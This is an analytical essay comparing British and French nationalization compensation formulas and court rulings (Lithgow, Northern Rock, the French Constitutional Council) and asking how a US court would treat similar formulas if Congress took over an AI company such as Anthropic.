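The Labour Party had promised the takeover before it won office in the election of 28 February 1974. It announced the compensation terms a year later, but two bills ran out of time and the Act did not pass until March 1977. The European Court of Human Rights' *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986) sets out the formula. Owners of listed shares would receive the average price over the six months that ended on election day. Owners of unlisted shares would receive what their shares would have fetched had they been listed on the stock exchange in the same six months. If the two sides could not agree on that figure, an arbitration tribunal would set it, but nobody could argue there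 that the formula was unfair.

The government chose those six months to get a price not yet distorted by the prospect of nationalization. To estimate a share price for an unlisted company, the government's accountants usually took the profits that investors would have known about or expected at the time and multiplied them by the price-to-profit ratio of similar listed companies.

The price depended heavily on the multiple applied to expected profits. The shareholders' representative for the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), Britain's main aerospace manufacturer, argued that it would have been worth £255 million in 1974, or just over 20 times its expected profits. The government's accountants suggested £31 million to £35 million. In 1980 the two sides settled on about £115 million, roughly nine times the same expected profits. The government then deducted £19.7 million for dividends BAC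 had paid after the reference period began, and paid £95 million.

The owners' main complaint was that the formula ignored three years of growth.

| Company | Pre-tax profit, 1973 | Pre-tax profit, 1976 | Compensation | Owners' valuation at the takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAC | £13.7 million | £39.9 million | £95 million | £350 million |
| Vosper Thornycroft | £1.7 million | £5.5 million | £5.3 million | £37.7 million |
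| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £3.0 million | £4.9 million | £6.0 million | £16.0 million |
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £2.2 million | £3.7 million | £14.5 million | £25.0 million |

Vosper Thornycroft's owners received less than one year's profit. The valuations in the last column came from the owners' side and include a premium for control, and the government never accepted them. But a new Conservative government said in 1980 that the terms had been "grossly unfair to some of the companies". It still kept the terms, because many people had already sold shares based on them.

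The owners took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a treaty that protects property. The court read the treaty as normally requiring a payment "reasonably related" to the property's value, but said economic reform could justify paying less than full market value. It would accept Parliament's judgment unless that judgment was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

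The court held, by 13 votes to five, that Britain could ignore the later growth. It reasoned that a government nationalizing a whole industry needs one formula, fixed in advance. The formula already counted any growth that a prudent investor could have foreseen in early 1974. The government had also taken the risk that companies would lose value before the takeover, so it could keep the gains.

That last argument is weak. When Drypool, a shipbuilder on the list, became insolvent, the government dropped it from the bill instead of paying the old price. The court treated this as a single exception, but a government that can take the companies that grow and drop the ones that fail has something close to a free option.

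The five dissenting judges accepted the formula's starting point but objected that Parliament had taken about 18 months longer than planned and had added no way to adjust the price. They thought the resulting distortion was disproportionate for at least three of the companies, including Vosper Thornycroft.

The court also rejected the claim for a control premium, by 17 votes to one. It wrote that a nationalizing state acts "by compulsion and not by inducement" and so need not match a takeover bid. The court doubted that anyone would have bought such large blocks of shares in these industries.

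For a frontier AI company, how old the price was would matter far more than the premium. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. If an Act had taken the company in November 2026 at that price, the gap between valuation and taking would have been about half as long as Britain's, but the price would have been only 4% of the offering valuation. Counting foreseeable growth would not have raised the price, because the March 2025 valuation already included whatever growth investors foresaw.

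The loss would have fallen mostly on founders, early employees and early investors. Britain's Act generally valued unlisted shares issued after the reference period at their issue price, so later investors in Anthropic would have got their money back.

A frozen price also discourages investment. In December 1974, the chairman of Brooke Marine, another of the shipbuilders, asked the government to approve some development work, partly to protect its compensation. The government refused to promise that the work would count toward compensation. The owners of an AI lab in that position would have little financial reason to pay for the next training run.

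### A bank priced as if nobody had rescued it

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, raised much of its money from financial markets, which stopped lending to it in August 2007. On paper its assets still exceeded its debts, but it could not pay them as they fell due. After the news leaked, depositors withdrew £4.45 billion in a few days. The Bank of England lent it about £27 billion by the end of the year, and the Treasury guaranteed another £29 billion.

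The British government nationalized Northern Rock on 22 February 2008. The bank's shares had last traded at 90 pence, which valued it at about £379 million.

Parliament did not let the valuer use that price. The *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, Section 5* (2008) required the valuer to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all financial assistance and would give none in future, except for the Bank's ordinary lending in the money markets on its usual terms. A Treasury order also required the valuer to assume that Northern Rock could not continue as a going concern and was already in administration, a British insolvency procedure.

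The valuer, Andrew Caldwell, valued Northern Rock's shares at nothing. More than 440 former shareholders appealed, and the hedge fund Harbinger argued most of their case. According to the Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011), the main dispute was over the meaning of "withdrawn". Caldwell assumed that the bank had sold assets and repaid the loans just before the takeover. Harbinger argued that he should assume only that the Bank of England had demanded repayment, and that the bank would then have repaid the money over a five-year administration. Brick Court Chambers' *Upper Tribunal upholds nil valuation of Northern Rock* (2011) puts the valuation sought at £1.6 billion.

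A simplified example shows why the timing mattered. Suppose a bank has assets with a book value of £100 billion and debts of £97 billion, including £24 billion to the central bank, which leaves its shareholders a stake of £3 billion. If the bank has to repay the central bank during a panic, when buyers pay 15% below book value, it must sell assets with a book value of £28.2 billion to raise the £24 billion. The £4.2 billion loss wipes out the shareholders' stake. If the bank can sell slowly at book value, they keep their £3 billion.

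The tribunal agreed with Caldwell's reading, and Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation* (2013) reports that the shareholders lost again on appeal. The valuer of Bradford & Bingley, a second nationalized bank, also arrived at a value of zero, and the Upper Tribunal's *Bradford and Bingley Applicants v Peter Clokey as the Independent Valuer* found no realistic challenge to that result.

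Other shareholders challenged the assumptions themselves. They lost in the British courts in 2009 and in the European Court of Human Rights in 2012 (*Grainger and Others v. The United Kingdom*). Their best argument was that someone who saves another person's perishable goods deserves a reward but shouldn't get to keep the goods. The government had charged a penal rate of interest, expected full repayment and hoped to resell the bank at a profit. A year later it rescued two larger banks, RBS and HBOS, without wiping out their shareholders.

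The judges unanimously dismissed the complaint as "manifestly ill-founded". They reasoned that Britain had not owed the shareholders a rescue, so it could refuse to pay them for value that existed only because of the rescue. Paying would also have encouraged other banks to take risks in the hope of similar help. Some of the claimants had weak grounds for complaint. One investment fund, SRM, bought its 11.5% stake after the rescue began, when it was obvious that the bank depended on public money. But there were also some 150,000 small shareholders, many of whom had owned their shares for years.

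A US court might accept the first part of this approach. Under *Fuller*, the government does not have to pay for value that comes from a special benefit it could have withdrawn, and an emergency loan repayable on demand looks much like a grazing permit. An American judge has reached a similar result without instruction from Congress. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent to the insurer AIG and demanded 79.9% of its shares in return. In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims found that demand unlawful but awarded the shareholders nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later overturned the finding of illegality, holding that the claim belonged to AIG and not to the shareholder who had sued.

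Judge Wheeler found after a trial that AIG would have failed, whereas Northern Rock's valuer had to assume insolvency. If Congress ordered a court to assume that an AI lab was bankrupt, the lab's owners should at least be allowed to prove that private lenders would have saved it.

Congress might also want to define "assistance" broadly. The British Act covered loans, guarantees and similar financial support. An American version that also covered export controls, research grants and federal contracts could remove much of a healthy company's value. A court should still count the value of at least the export controls, because they benefit every American lab.

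### The formula that France had to rewrite

In December 1981 the French parliament voted to nationalize five industrial groups, 36 banks and two financial companies, as the rapporteur Michel Charzat recounted in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 26 janvier* (1982). The law priced listed companies with a weighted formula:

P = 0.5S + 0.25B + 0.25(10E)

P is the total price, S is the company's average stock market value from 1978 to 1980, B is the net assets shown in its accounts, and E is its average yearly profit. Unlisted banks had no S, so the law gave equal weight to B and ten times E.

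Opposition legislators sent the law to France's Constitutional Council, which can block a law before it takes effect. The Council's *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982) accepted the nationalizations but rejected the price. It relied on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which requires just compensation, paid in advance. Shareholders were entitled to compensation for their loss as of the day of the transfer, excluding any effect the prospect of nationalization had on the value of their shares.

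The Council found four main faults in the formula:

- It used share prices up to four years old and made no correction for inflation.
- It averaged those prices over three years, although some companies' shares had risen while others had fallen.
- It left out the assets and profits of subsidiaries, so the price depended on how a group arranged its accounts.
- It deprived shareholders of their dividends for 1981.

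To see the second fault, suppose one company's value rises from 100 to 150 to 200 over three years, while another's falls from 200 to 150 to 100. Both average 150, but the first is now worth twice as much as the second. The Council accepted that lawmakers needed a quick, simple method and that its results could be somewhat approximate. But it held that convenience did not justify such unequal treatment, or the substantial underpayment that resulted in many cases.

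The formula for unlisted banks was worse because there was no share price to reduce the errors. It would also give absurd results for an AI company. A lab with no profits and $130 billion of net assets, almost all in cash, would be priced at $65 billion, about half its cash.

The Council held that the law could not take effect without its pricing rules, so the government had to rewrite them. Within two weeks, the National Assembly passed a new bill without a vote, using a constitutional procedure recorded in the Sénat's *Projet de loi de nationalisation* (1982). The new law priced listed shares at their highest monthly average between October 1980 and March 1981, before the Socialists won the presidency, and added 14% for inflation. It also paid for the missing dividends and left the unlisted banks to a valuation commission. The Council approved it in February 1982, and the total compensation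 was roughly 40 billion francs.

The owners received bonds instead of cash. The Council allowed this because the owners could sell the bonds at once, the interest matched that on government debt, and the state would repay the bonds over 15 years. A US court would probably look at what the bonds were worth on the day the owners received them, as in the Conrail case.

In the same decision, the Council refused to require compensation for outside shareholders in subsidiaries of some of the nationalized groups. These shareholders feared that a state-controlled parent would cut their dividends and lower the value of their shares, but the Council found that their legal rights had not changed and that the harm was only a possibility. If the US government took only Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares, which carry control, it could use the same reasoning to argue against compensating the public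 shareholders.

### Which formulas could a US court reject?

The Strasbourg court asks whether a price is reasonably related to value, and lets governments pay less than the market price for good public reasons. The Fifth Amendment normally entitles the owner to full market value, and Congress cannot fix the amount. The French Council's standard is closer to the American one, but it still let lawmakers approximate the value. The *Lithgow* ruling caused some alarm even in Britain, where Lord Harris of High Cross asked whether it gave other countries a precedent for expropriating British-owned assets (Hansard, 1986).

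A US court would almost certainly reject Britain's 1977 formula if it were the owners' only remedy. Under *Kirby*, an owner can reopen a valuation if the property's value has changed materially by the day of the taking. A court could try to remove the effect of the takeover plan from the price, as Britain did, but it would have to update the price to the day of the taking.

Adjusting BAC's £115 million for the rise in British share prices between February 1974 and April 1977, about 31%, would lift it to £150 million. The owners valued the company at £275 million before any control premium. Most of the remaining gap presumably came from disagreement about BAC's own growth, which a US court would count unless the government's plans had caused it.

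A US court could also refuse a control premium if the owners failed to prove one, but it should not refuse to hear their evidence just because a statute excludes it.

France's first formula would fail for the same reasons it failed in Paris. The second is much better but would still be risky for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose share price rose about 41% between May and November 2026. Adding 14% to the May price would have left its owners about 19% short of the offering price.

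It is harder to predict how a US court would treat the assumptions used to value Northern Rock. The court could leave out the value of emergency loans if the evidence showed that the company would have failed without them. It would probably reject an order to assume insolvency if the evidence suggested the company was solvent.

Congress could still use a formula to calculate a quick first payment if the owners could sue for anything more they were owed. Taxpayers would bear the risk that the payment was too high, because the Fifth Amendment does not stop Congress from paying more than just compensation.
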